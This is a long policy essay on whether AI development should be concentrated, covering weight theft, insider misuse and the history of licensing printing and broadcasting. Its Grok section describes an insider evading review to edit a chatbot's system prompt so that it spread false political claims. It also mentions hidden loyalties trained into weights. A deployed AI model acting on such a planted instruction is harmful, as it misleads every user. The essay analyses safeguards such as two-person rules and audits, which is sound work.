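Model weights are easier to secure when fewer people and companies hold them. RAND advises companies to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Reaching SL5, RAND's highest security level, would probably require help from intelligence agencies, which could work closely with a few companies but would struggle to do so with hundreds.

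But a laboratory that holds one of the few frontier models is also worth a top-priority operation. SL5 is meant to stop such operations, and no company could stop one when RAND wrote its report. Khanna told the companies that no country's security and economy had ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few firms. RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, but a state can try repeatedly, often with tools built for other targets. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, twenty attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

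Concentration therefore helps most against criminals and terrorists. Three laboratories that reliably meet SL3 should keep most of them out, while laboratories at SL2 would be easier to break into, and a hundred of them would offer many more targets. Criminals might publish or sell a stolen model, which would make it available to the people Bostrom has in mind when he argues for fewer holders. A rival state would be more likely to keep a stolen model to itself, but it would then have to guard its copy, and governments have lost control of such secrets before, including Pakistan's centrifuge designs and the NSA's EternalBlue.

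A laboratory can prevent outsiders from distilling a model by never releasing it. A rival that wanted the model's abilities would then have to develop them itself or steal the weights, so a laboratory most needs SL5 for the models it considers too dangerous to sell.

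## Misuse by insiders: the 2001 anthrax letters and Grok

Most barriers around a laboratory check whether a person is allowed to be there. Five independent barriers might stop all but one in 100,000 attempts by outsiders, but an employee with a pass for all five gets through every time, even though each barrier works as designed. The atomic spies had to carry secrets out, but other insiders can do harm with the equipment at their own desk or bench.

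### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, including two postal workers and a 94-year-old woman whose mail had probably picked up spores from one of the letters. About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution. The Postal Service closed two large sorting centres, one of them for more than three years.

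The FBI and postal inspectors investigated for seven years. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, sent the letters and acted alone. Investigators traced the spores to a flask in his charge. They also learned that he had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing and could not explain why. The department suggested that he feared the Army would end his vaccine programme, which gained new support after the attacks. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

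Steven Hatfill, who had also worked at Fort Detrick, had been publicly suspected earlier. The department cleared him after the genetic work pointed to the flask, because he had never had access to the rooms where Ivins kept it.

The FBI asked for an independent review of that genetic work, and the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) judged the link to the flask "not as conclusive as stated" by the Justice Department. The spores in the letters and the flask shared several mutations, but the FBI had not rigorously explored whether the same mutations could have arisen separately. *Anthrax* (2014), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, added that the FBI had given no measure of uncertainty for its genetic evidence and that one of its four contractors had skipped a key check on its test. Neither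 body took a position on whether Ivins was guilty.

These criticisms weaken the scientific evidence against Ivins but not the rest of the case, such as the night hours. They also bear more on whether Ivins was guilty than on whether an insider was involved. Nobody has recorded a natural outbreak of this strain since scientists isolated it in 1981, so the spores almost certainly came from a laboratory culture. Laboratories in several countries held the strain, and the National Research Council wanted further review of inconsistent traces from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. Whoever sent the letters probably had legitimate access to a laboratory or a source who did.

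### Why vetting missed Ivins

A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later read Ivins's medical records at the Justice Department's request. CBS News' *Panel* recounts their conclusion that his psychiatric history would have barred him from handling anthrax if the Army had known about it when hiring him in 1980. He left that history off his annual medical forms, but he had given background investigators the name of a psychiatrist, whom they never interviewed. In his last months at the laboratory, colleagues saw his condition worsen and did not report it. The Army let him work with the strain until November 2007, six years after the letters, and in that time he supplied samples to the FBI's investigation.

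The warning signs are easier to see in hindsight. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) points out that Ivins, if he was guilty, was one rogue insider in about 60 years, during which several thousand scientists and technicians could have done the same. Suppose that one cleared person in 5,000 is dangerous, and that a psychological screening catches 90% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Screening 10,000 people would flag about 500 harmless people and about two dangerous ones. No real test is known to be that accurate. A federal advisory board on biosecurity found little evidence that screening programmes can predict who will become a threat, and some scientists told GAO that intrusive ones damage morale.

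The standard check for people who want access to the most dangerous agents is much narrower. The FBI searches databases for criminal convictions and long involuntary stays in psychiatric hospitals, so voluntary treatment would not appear. The government denied access to 18 people in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2025), which regulates this work.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2009 that "a determined adversary cannot be prevented from obtaining very dangerous biological materials". It advised the government to make obtaining them harder and to prepare to limit the effects of an attack. Decentralists recommend something close to the second measure.

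### How biodefence multiplied the insiders

After the attacks, the US government spent about $1 billion a year on new biodefence research. Agencies, universities and companies built laboratories for it, and nobody was in charge of deciding how many the country needed. According to GAO, the number of laboratories of the second-highest safety level registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. Over the same years, the number of people the CDC had cleared for access to dangerous agents rose from 8,335 to 10,365. GAO warned that the risk from insiders might grow with the number of trained scientists. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* also warned that the new laboratories could become a source of materials or training for an attacker.

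The number of people is the better measure of that risk, and it grew by 24% while the number of laboratories more than tripled. If one cleared person in 5,000 were dangerous, this growth would have raised the expected number of dangerous insiders from 1.7 to 2.1. The calculation is very uncertain because it depends on a single case in 60 years, which is compatible with a true rate about forty times lower or five times higher. The figures also include maintenance and security staff, and they miss the first part of the expansion because they begin three years after the attacks.

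Supervision did not keep pace with the number of laboratories. In 2004 the CDC had 25 inspectors for the 415 laboratories, or about 17 laboratories each. By 2008 it had a smaller budget and 28 inspectors, each with about 49 laboratories. Ghaffarzadegan's simulated guard force had the same problem.

GAO argued in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) that more laboratories necessarily mean more risk for the country as a whole, because each adds a small chance of an accident. The White House science office disagreed. GAO's argument follows from the formula for many holders only if the risk at each laboratory stays about the same. Tripling the number of laboratories would leave the total risk about the same if each one cut its risk by two thirds, but nobody had measured whether the risk at each laboratory had fallen.

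The expansion also had benefits. Between October and December 2001, a national network of laboratories tested more than 120,000 samples for anthrax, and many states had little capacity of their own. By 2009 every state had at least one high-containment public health laboratory. Much of this distributed defence can be done without giving dangerous agents to more laboratories, because some diagnostic work needs only genetic probes and inactivated material. A government could therefore spread testing widely while keeping live stocks in a few places.

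### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on his social network, X. Like most chatbots, it receives a system prompt, a set of written instructions that shapes all its answers. An employee who can edit the prompt can change the chatbot's behaviour within minutes, without retraining the model or stealing anything.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited Grok's system prompt. Grok began making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to questions on other subjects. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy. It applied to the version of Grok that answers on X, so anyone who asked it a question there could have received the false claims. Users noticed, and the problem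 lasted several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

xAI had blamed an unauthorised change once before, after Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation in February 2025. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that by May xAI had a review process for edits to the prompt, but that whoever made the May change got around it. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff watch for bad answers around the clock.

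Neowin (2025) notes that xAI did not disclose who made the change. Outsiders have only the company's word that it was unauthorised, and cannot tell whether that person was a junior engineer or someone a reviewer would hesitate to refuse. Around the same time, Grok's output also cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same edit was responsible.

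The edit was also unusually easy to spot. A person who asks about baseball and gets an answer about South Africa knows something is wrong. If the instruction had only made Grok slightly favor one political party, users might have taken months to notice, or never noticed. The known cases of this kind of misuse are therefore likely to be the clumsy ones.

### How far one insider can reach

If ten people at a company can edit a prompt, the company can vet them all carefully and examine every change they make. The CDC could not watch 10,365 people that closely. But a change by any one of the ten can reach every user at once.

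Suppose one chatbot serves a whole country, ten employees can edit its prompt, and each has a 1% chance of misusing this access in a given year. The chance of at least one incident is about 10%, and an incident affects everyone. If ten companies with ten such employees each share the users equally, the chance rises to 63%, but each incident affects only a tenth of the population. The expected number of people affected is the same either way. Most people would prefer more frequent but smaller incidents, especially before an election, when false information that reaches everyone could change the result.

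Dangerous pathogens are different because splitting the work among more laboratories does not reduce the harm that one insider can do. An insider at any one of ten laboratories with the same contagious virus could start the same epidemic, so ten times as many insiders means about ten times the expected harm. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, which is one reason the 2001 attacks did not kill more people.

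When an employee of an AI company edits a model's system prompt, the change affects only that company's users, and the company can restore the old text in minutes. An employee who copies the weights of a model with dangerous abilities puts everyone at risk, whichever company he works for, and the company cannot undo the copying. Splitting the industry among many companies therefore limits the harm from an edited prompt but makes it more likely that an employee somewhere will copy dangerous weights.

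### Two-person rules, logs and outside audits

A two-person rule requires a second qualified person to be present or give approval before anyone takes a dangerous step. If one cleared person in 5,000 is malicious and partners are chosen at random, both people will be malicious in only one pair in 25 million. The rule would have kept Ivins from working alone at night. But it slows research and may require more cleared staff, which increases the number of insiders.

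Real pairs offer less protection than this figure suggests. Partners come to trust each other and stop checking, which is a case of what Sagan calls social shirking. Ivins's colleagues did not report him even when they could see that he was unwell. xAI's review process was also meant to stop anyone from changing the prompt alone, but one person still did. A company can prevent this with software that refuses any edit without a second approval, but its administrators could switch the check off. A chief executive may also be able to order both people to approve. Requiring approval from people in separate institutions would make that harder.

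Logs of who did what and when work poorly for microbes, because an insider can take an amount too small to notice and grow more from it. GAO concluded that no available technology could make an inventory of biological material completely reliable. Software is easier to track because a system can save the exact text of every edit and the account that made it. xAI could give the time of the May change to within minutes. However, a log mainly helps after the event, and only if the culprit cannot alter it and somebody reads it. Ivins's night hours became important evidence only after genetic work had pointed to his flask, six years after the letters.

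Outside auditors can miss things too. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught a serious infection from a bacterium she was not authorised to work with. CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later and found no problems, because nobody yet knew she was infected. After doctors diagnosed her in April, the university failed to make the legally required report to the CDC. An independent watchdog group found the case about a year later in papers it had obtained under Texas's freedom of information law. The Scientist reports that GAO later criticised the federal inspection programme for a lack of independent oversight. The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* (2025), but laboratories also have to be safe between inspections.

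Publishing Grok's prompts lets anyone audit them, which is better than waiting for Grok to give strange answers. But readers see only the text that xAI posts, and an insider who evades the review might also keep his edit off GitHub. Publishing the prompts also would not reveal a bias that someone trained into the weights, including a hidden loyalty to one person. To find that, auditors would need access to the model and its training records.

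## Licensing of printing and broadcasting as a political tool

A government that licensed AI models would be using a power that governments have already used on printing and broadcasting. England licensed books and printing presses until 1695, and since 1927 the United States has required radio stations, and later television stations, to serve the "public interest" in return for a licence. The people who misused these systems were usually in charge of them or had business with them, and none had to break in.

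### The Stationers' monopoly

In 1557 Queen Mary granted a royal charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, booksellers and bookbinders. It had 97 members, according to UWM Libraries' *Expiration of the Licensing Act*. From then on, only its members and people with special royal permission could print anything for sale in England. A member who wanted to publish a book got the guild's approval and entered the title in its register, which gave him the sole right to print it. In the charter's preamble the Crown complained of "seditious and heretical books", so many historians have seen the charter as a bargain in which the guild received a monopoly and the Catholic queen gained enforcers with a commercial reason to hunt down illegal presses.

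In *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, the legal historian Deazley (2008) doubts that the exchange was so deliberate. The guild had been asking for a charter since 1542, probably for ordinary business reasons. Mary still had to issue a proclamation against heretical books a year after granting it. Her Protestant successor, Elizabeth, confirmed the charter with its praise of Catholic doctrine intact. Official approval before printing was also rare at first. Only about 50 of the roughly 1,600 titles the guild registered between 1557 and 1571 had a recorded licence, nearly all from the Church. By the 1580s the share with Church approval had reached 42%. The bargain therefore took decades to develop, and in the early years the guild probably gained more than the Crown did.

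The Licensing Act of 1662 was the most complete form of the bargain. The monarchy had just returned after the civil war, and *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) recounts that Charles II blamed the war partly on the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press". Under the Act, every book needed a licence before printing. Senior judges licensed law books, the secretaries of state licensed books on history and politics, and the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London licensed most of the rest. The licenser could keep a copy of the manuscript so that nobody could alter the text afterwards.

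Parliament also limited the number of presses. The preamble to *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing* (Statutes of the Realm) describes this as the surest way to prevent seditious books. Nobody new could become a master printer until deaths had reduced the number to twenty, not counting the printers to the king and the universities. The archbishop and the bishop then filled any vacancy. The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* required each printer to pledge £300 that he would print only licensed books. Carpenters and smiths who made parts for a press had to tell the Stationers' Company who their customers were, much as some AI proposals would have chip makers report their buyers. With a warrant from the king or a secretary of state, the king's messengers could search any house, by day or night, on suspicion of unlicensed books.

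Enforcement was a problem because guild members made money from printing, including illegal printing. Roger L'Estrange, who became the king's Surveyor of the Press in 1663, complained that the printers and booksellers who were supposed to enforce the rules were undermining them.

### Milton's objection to licensing

Parliament had used licensing against its own enemies during the civil war. In 1641 it abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court behind the earlier controls, but in 1643 it introduced its own licensing order. The poet John Milton attacked this order in his pamphlet *Areopagitica* (1644, available from Econlib).

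Milton argued that a licenser's work, reading other people's manuscripts all day, was so tedious that no able person would do it for long, and that it would pass to people who were "ignorant, imperious, and remiss, or basely pecuniary". A good licenser might also have a bad successor. Milton did not believe that any twenty men, however capable, could judge all the learning in England. He thought any government could be misinformed, and would be misinformed sooner if the liberty of printing was "reduced into the power of a few".

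He also thought the order was failing, because a royalist newspaper that attacked Parliament still appeared every week. He suspected that "old patentees and monopolizers" in the book trade had persuaded Parliament to pass the order for their own benefit.

Milton accepted some control of the press. He approved of an earlier rule that printers, and if possible authors, register their names, and he would have let the authorities burn a libellous book after it was published. He would not have tolerated Catholicism. In 1651 he worked as a licenser for a government newspaper. He opposed letting a few people decide in advance what everyone else may read, but his argument leaves room for punishing those who do harm.

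### Why Parliament let the Act lapse

The Licensing Act expired in 1679, came back in 1685 and expired for good in May 1695. The House of Lords wanted to renew it, but on 17 April 1695 the House of Commons adopted eighteen reasons for refusing. About two thirds concerned the book trade. The Stationers' Company had the sole right to print most classical authors, and scholars had to pay extravagant prices for its inaccurate editions. Imported books could rot at the docks while their owner waited for the Company and a bishop to send inspectors, because the law set no deadline. It also set no fee for a licence, so licensers could charge what they liked. The Commons added that the Act had not achieved its purpose, since the ordinary courts could already impose every penalty it contained for seditious books.

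The most political of the eighteen reasons was that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining the word. The Commons pointed out that "offensive" would have meant something different if James II, the Catholic king who had lost his throne in 1688, were still ruling. A later government can inherit such a power intact. In 1933, the Nazis took over a radio system that their predecessors had centralized the year before.

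The philosopher John Locke had supplied many of these arguments to his friend Edward Clarke, the member who presented them. Locke defended free expression, writing in a passage quoted in Free Speech History's *1695* that people should be free to print whatever they could say and should answer for it afterwards if they broke the law. But he directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". Deazley concludes that the monopoly did more than love of liberty to bring the Act down. Regulatory capture here helped end the control regime by giving people who might have tolerated censorship a reason to oppose it.

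The government could still punish authors and printers, mainly through the law of seditious libel, which it used against Daniel Defoe over a 1702 pamphlet, according to Literary Encyclopedia's *Lapse of the Licensing Act* (2005). As late as 1762, a secretary of state issued a warrant to search a writer's house for "very seditious papers", according to the report of *Entick v. Carrington*. A court ruled the search unlawful in 1765. Parliament also began taxing newspapers in 1712, with a stamp tax of a penny for a full sheet, which lasted until 1855, and a shilling for each advertisement, according to Fleet Street Heritage.

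These controls were weaker than licensing. A prosecutor could usually act only after people had read the offending work, and then had to persuade a court. The tax made every newspaper more expensive, but it did not let a minister block a particular one. Printers set up in towns such as Birmingham and Chester, and the number of newspapers printed in England each year rose from under a million in 1690 to fourteen million in 1780, according to History Today's *Newspapers and Politics in the 18th century*.

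### Radio interference and the public interest

Radio gave governments a better reason for licensing than printing had. Two nearby stations broadcasting on the same frequency make each other unintelligible, and neither can prevent it alone. Until 1926 the US commerce secretary, Herbert Hoover, assigned frequencies under a 1912 law. A federal court then ruled that the law gave him no power to do so. Almost 200 new stations went on the air in about seven months, using whatever frequencies they liked.

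Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created the Federal Radio Commission. The commission could license a station for up to three years if doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Act forbade the commission to censor programmes. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over the commission's work in 1934.

Licensing stopped stations from interfering with each other, but a regulator needs to control only a station's frequency, power, location and hours to do that. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the government could have sold frequencies as private property and left disputes about interference to the courts. That system would still have needed a register, but nobody would have had to judge whether a station served the public.

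The commission soon began to judge what people said on the air also. In 1931 it refused to renew the licence of a Los Angeles station on which the preacher Robert Shuler attacked local officials, Catholics and Jews. An appeal court upheld the refusal the next year, reasoning that Shuler could still say what he liked but had no right to say it by radio.

In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the national networks challenged FCC limits on the contracts by which they controlled local stations. They argued that the FCC could regulate only the technical side of radio. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that the commission also had to determine "the composition of that traffic". Because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, the government had to choose among applicants. But the Court said Congress had not authorized the FCC to choose on the basis of their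 political views.

*Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) concerned the Fairness Doctrine, an FCC policy that required stations to cover controversial issues and air opposing views. A Pennsylvania radio station had broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. The Court ruled for Cook without dissent and held that the rights of listeners came before those of broadcasters. Five years later, the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers. Newspapers needed no licence, so the government had no comparable power over them.

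### Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon

The justices in *Red Lion* apparently did not know that Cook's complaint had grown out of a campaign by the Democratic Party. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, uncovered the story in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976). In 1963, people working with the Kennedy administration used the Fairness Doctrine to demand free airtime from stations that broadcast attacks on its nuclear test ban treaty. The party repeated the tactic in 1964, during Lyndon Johnson's presidential campaign against Barry Goldwater. Friendly reports that it sent 1,035 letters to stations and obtained 1,678 hours of free time. A former Kennedy official told him that the campaign's organizers had hoped to make right-wing broadcasts too expensive to continue.

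The doctrine suited this purpose because stations had to give free time for replies even to paid programmes. A small station that sold half an hour to a conservative preacher could therefore owe his critics a free half hour and also have to explain itself to the FCC, so it was cheaper to drop him. Other officials and activists had sincere reasons for supporting the doctrine, and some stations did broadcast only one side, which made it easy to present a partisan complaint as public-spirited.

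In 1972, The Washington Post was investigating the Watergate burglary. On 15 September, a White House recording captured President Richard Nixon telling aides that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" when its owner's television licences came up for renewal. Within a few months, several groups that included supporters of Nixon had challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. Nobody has proved that the White House arranged this. The Post continued its investigation and the company kept both licences, but the paper's publisher, Katharine Graham, wrote in her memoir that the defence cost more than a million dollars.

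### The FCC and Jimmy Kimmel

In September 2025 the comedian Jimmy Kimmel said on his ABC show that the "MAGA gang" was trying to score political points from the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, responded on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way", and that companies could change their conduct or face more work from the FCC. Disney, which owns ABC, suspended the show. It brought Kimmel back six days later, after criticism from entertainers and some conservatives, including Senator Ted Cruz, according to KIOS's *FCC orders early license renewal for ABC stations* (2026).

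The dispute resumed in April 2026, when Kimmel joked that Melania Trump had the glow of "an expectant widow". The president called for ABC to fire him. A day later, on 28 April, the FCC ordered the eight stations that ABC owns to apply for licence renewal within 30 days. Their licences were not due for renewal until between 2028 and 2031.

The order did not mention Kimmel. In the text quoted in TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026), the FCC said that it was already investigating whether Disney had broken a ban on discrimination, and that its rules allow an early review when an investigation needs one. Carr had criticized Disney's diversity policies. CinemaBlend's *FCC Commissioner Has Strong Advice For Jimmy Kimmel And ABC* reports that FCC commissioner Anna Gomez called the order "unprecedented and politically motivated".

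The order's timing and rarity favour Gomez's explanation. Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026) describes the order as the first for a major broadcaster in 50 years. But the discrimination inquiry began before the joke, so Carr's explanation could be partly true. A regulator with many grounds for opening a review can nearly always find a lawful reason to do so, and outsiders have to guess at the motive.

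The stations applied "under protest" on 28 May. In July ABC asked the FCC to dismiss the review. *ABC Calls on FCC to Dismiss Early Renewal License Review* (Patton, 2026) reports more than 140,000 comments supporting the stations from the areas they serve. Disney and ABC sued the FCC in August, alleging "a retaliatory campaign" (CBS News, *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals*, 2026). Carr answered that Disney had chosen the wrong time and the wrong court (Hearn, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*, 2026). On 1 October he insisted that the FCC had made no decision about the eight licences.

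### How a threat works without a revocation

Awful Announcing's *FCC files 'early-renewal order' threatening Disney/ABC's broadcast licenses* (2026) points out that Disney will probably keep its licences. But a regulator who almost never revokes a licence can still influence what stations broadcast, because a company may cancel programmes to avoid a review. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's stations are worth $2 billion, and a hostile review would bring a 1% chance of losing them and $10 million in legal costs. The expected cost of the review is then $30 million. If the company believed that cancelling a programme would avert the review, it would expect to save money by cancelling any programme that earned less than that.

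Courts usually review an agency's decision only once it is final, so an owner who gives in early has no decision to appeal, and one who resists may have to pay lawyers for years before a court hears the case. The public may not notice the pressure either, because a programme that a nervous producer never commissions leaves no trace. The number of revoked licences is therefore a poor measure of how often the power has affected what people could watch.

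Other approvals can provide more leverage than the licence itself. In September 2025 Nexstar, a large owner of local stations, needed the FCC's consent to buy a rival, Tegna. Shortly before ABC suspended Kimmel, Nexstar said it would stop showing him, and Sinclair, another large owner, also dropped him. In April 2026, after the FCC had approved Nexstar's purchase, neither company took him off the air. The difference is what one would expect if the pending deal mattered, but two episodes cannot prove that it did. TV Tech lists Nexstar, Verizon, Paramount, Charter and AT&T among the companies that agreed to end their diversity programmes to get deals approved.

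### What licensing achieved, and who resisted

Licensing can also protect people from a broadcaster, as it did with WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. About 45% of the people in its main service area were Black, but the station promoted segregation and cut off network programmes about civil rights. In 1964 the United Church of Christ and local Black residents asked the FCC not to renew WLBT's licence. The FCC denied them a hearing and renewed the licence for a year. A federal appeal court ruled in 1966 that viewers had a right to take part in the renewal proceedings, and in 1969 it cancelled a further renewal and told the FCC to invite new applicants. A non-profit group took over the station in 1971.

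If WLBT had not needed a licence, its owners could have continued for as long as advertisers paid them. But the regulator twice sided with the station, and the viewers won only because an independent court overruled it. The case is good evidence for letting outsiders challenge a licensing body in court, but it gives less reason to expect the body itself to protect viewers.

Officials have also sometimes refused to use their power. The FCC abolished the Fairness Doctrine in 1987. When Donald Trump suggested in 2017 that NBC's licences could be challenged over its news coverage, Ajit Pai, the FCC chairman he had appointed, said the agency had no authority to revoke a licence over the content of a particular newscast. In 2025, Carr took a much broader view of the agency's powers. Kimmel's return also shows that public criticism can outweigh a threat, at least when the target is famous and the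 threat is made on a podcast. A station that quietly drops a local programme is unlikely to get the same support.

### From broadcasting licences to AI licences

Thierer's R Street Institute essay argues against state ownership of AI companies partly from the history of centralized control over communications technology. That history is also evidence about licensing, which leaves companies in private hands.

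Three features of the older systems would probably carry over to AI. First, a rule that a model must be "safe" or "in the public interest" would leave as much to an official's discretion as the ban on "offensive" books did. Second, licensees would need repeated approval, and more often than broadcasters do. American television licences last eight years, while a leading laboratory may release several models in one year. If each model needed its own licence, the laboratory would always be waiting for government approval. Third, there would be few licensees. England had about twenty master printers, and the world has perhaps half as many frontier laboratories. A minister can put pressure on ten companies more easily than on a thousand, and ten companies can more easily persuade a regulator to keep newcomers out, as critics of some AI companies already suspect them of doing.

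A licence for AI models would be meant to prevent a different kind of harm from a licence for books. Milton could leave a bad book to its critics because readers had time to hear the other side, and the state could later punish an author who broke the law. Neither remedy works against a new virus. If a model could guide an amateur through making one, punishing the developer afterwards would do little for the people who had already caught it. England could safely let its Licensing Act expire because the government had exaggerated the danger of unlicensed books, but that doesn't show that the danger from every unlicensed model is also exaggerated.

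Radio interference is the closer precedent for such a model, because one careless operator can harm everyone else, regardless of the operator's opinions. A regulator can measure interference without judging the content of programmes. Similarly, a licensing body could test whether a model gives workable help with a biological weapon without considering what it says about the president. But unlike a radio transmitter, a chatbot also answers questions about politics. A government that could delay a model's licence on safety grounds might use the delay to get more flattering answers, just as the discrimination inquiry may have been used to punish Kimmel's jokes.

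Thierer's history therefore supports strictly limited AI licensing better than it supports no licensing at all. A licensing law could sensibly follow the Commons' complaints of 1695 by defining what is forbidden, setting a deadline and a fee, and giving no company a say over its rivals' applications. The FCC's record suggests that the law should also grant licences that do not need regular renewal and a right to go to court as soon as a review begins. Even a narrow licence would not stop a government from applying pressure through some other power, such as the export controls behind the 2026 directive to Anthropic.

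## Industry influence on AI rules and chip export licences

Companies that build AI models and chips have hired many lobbyists to put pressure on regulators, whereas in the dispute over ABC's licences a regulator put pressure on a company. Some of this lobbying is useful, because officials who never spoke to engineers would write unworkable rules. Proving that a company wanted a rule is therefore not enough to show that the company captured it.

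### Telling capture from lobbying

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes good rules that companies lobbied for, as well as bad rules that officials devised without industry influence.

A draft bill that changed to suit a company after its lobbyists met the bill's author would be evidence of influence, if no public reason explained the change equally well. A rule that keeps newcomers out without making anyone safer would be evidence of harm, as would one that leaves companies to check themselves when an outside check was possible. Harm is harder to establish because people disagree about what the rules are for. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation.

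In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms welcome strict rules that shut out competitors. Most of the interviewees feared instead that companies would obtain weak rules or none.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024, mainly with legislative staff, academics and think-tank experts. They showed the interviewees a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct lobbying in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. Agenda-setting means steering which problems officials discuss, for instance by telling them that any regulation would make the US lose a race with China. Companies also move debates into technical detail, where they have the best data. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

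Hiring and funding are less visible forms of influence. An aide to Senator Chuck Schumer joined Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Academic researchers often depend on companies for money and for the computers that large models need. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that an industry facing regulation gains from casting doubt on the evidence of risk, as tobacco companies did.

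The interview counts measure how many experts thought a channel mattered, not how often it changed a rule. The table may have prompted some answers, and the researchers approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think companies had yet captured American AI policy. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They found 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about major AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. But news coverage is better evidence of what companies attempt than of why legislators vote as they do.

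### Altman's licensing agency

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. He said the rules should not hold back smaller companies. Critics replied that OpenAI, which already had lawyers and safety staff, could get a licence more easily than a newcomer. The Stationers' Company, a London guild that helped the English Crown enforce its controls on printing, had used its powers to protect its members' monopoly.

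If the tests and legal work for a licence cost $10 million, they would add 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run but double the cost of a $10 million one. An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when training runs cost a billion dollars. This is probably right for companies competing to build the best model, but not for those building cheaper ones. Lawmakers could exempt cheaper models, which would protect competition but let dangerous ones go unlicensed.

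Regulators can come to favour existing companies without any corruption. Thierer's R Street Institute essay quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for keeping a service going comes to identify the public's interest with the interests of the companies that supply it. President Carter later chose Kahn to help reform the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, but Kahn decided that the board was beyond reform and worked with Congress to dismantle it. A body that licensed the few laboratories on which the armed forces relied would face the same pressure to favour them.

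In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing of AI models above a computing threshold, and for powers like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to block or reverse a release. The FAA certifies that aircraft are safe but does not decide which airlines may compete, so established companies have less to gain from influencing it than from influencing an agency that does. It has still relied heavily on the industry, and let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max. Two of those aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019.

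### California's auditing laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on outside audits of AI, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

A very different early version of SB 813, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have had the attorney general choose private bodies to certify AI models. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry. The developer of a certified model could have used the certificate to defeat a lawsuit over injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that it was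 one of probably only a handful of qualified organisations.

That draft comes close to capture. It would have taken compensation away from injured people, and Fathom, the group promoting it, stood to gain. But Fathom was not an AI developer, and both the California Chamber of Commerce and lawyers for consumers opposed the bill.

Legislators then removed most of the bill's objectionable provisions. By May 2025, a certificate created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) gave developers no such protection. It proposed a seven-member commission to write standards, with two seats for AI businesses, one of them for a firm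 with fewer than 100 workers. AI safety groups supported this version, and technology trade associations opposed it.

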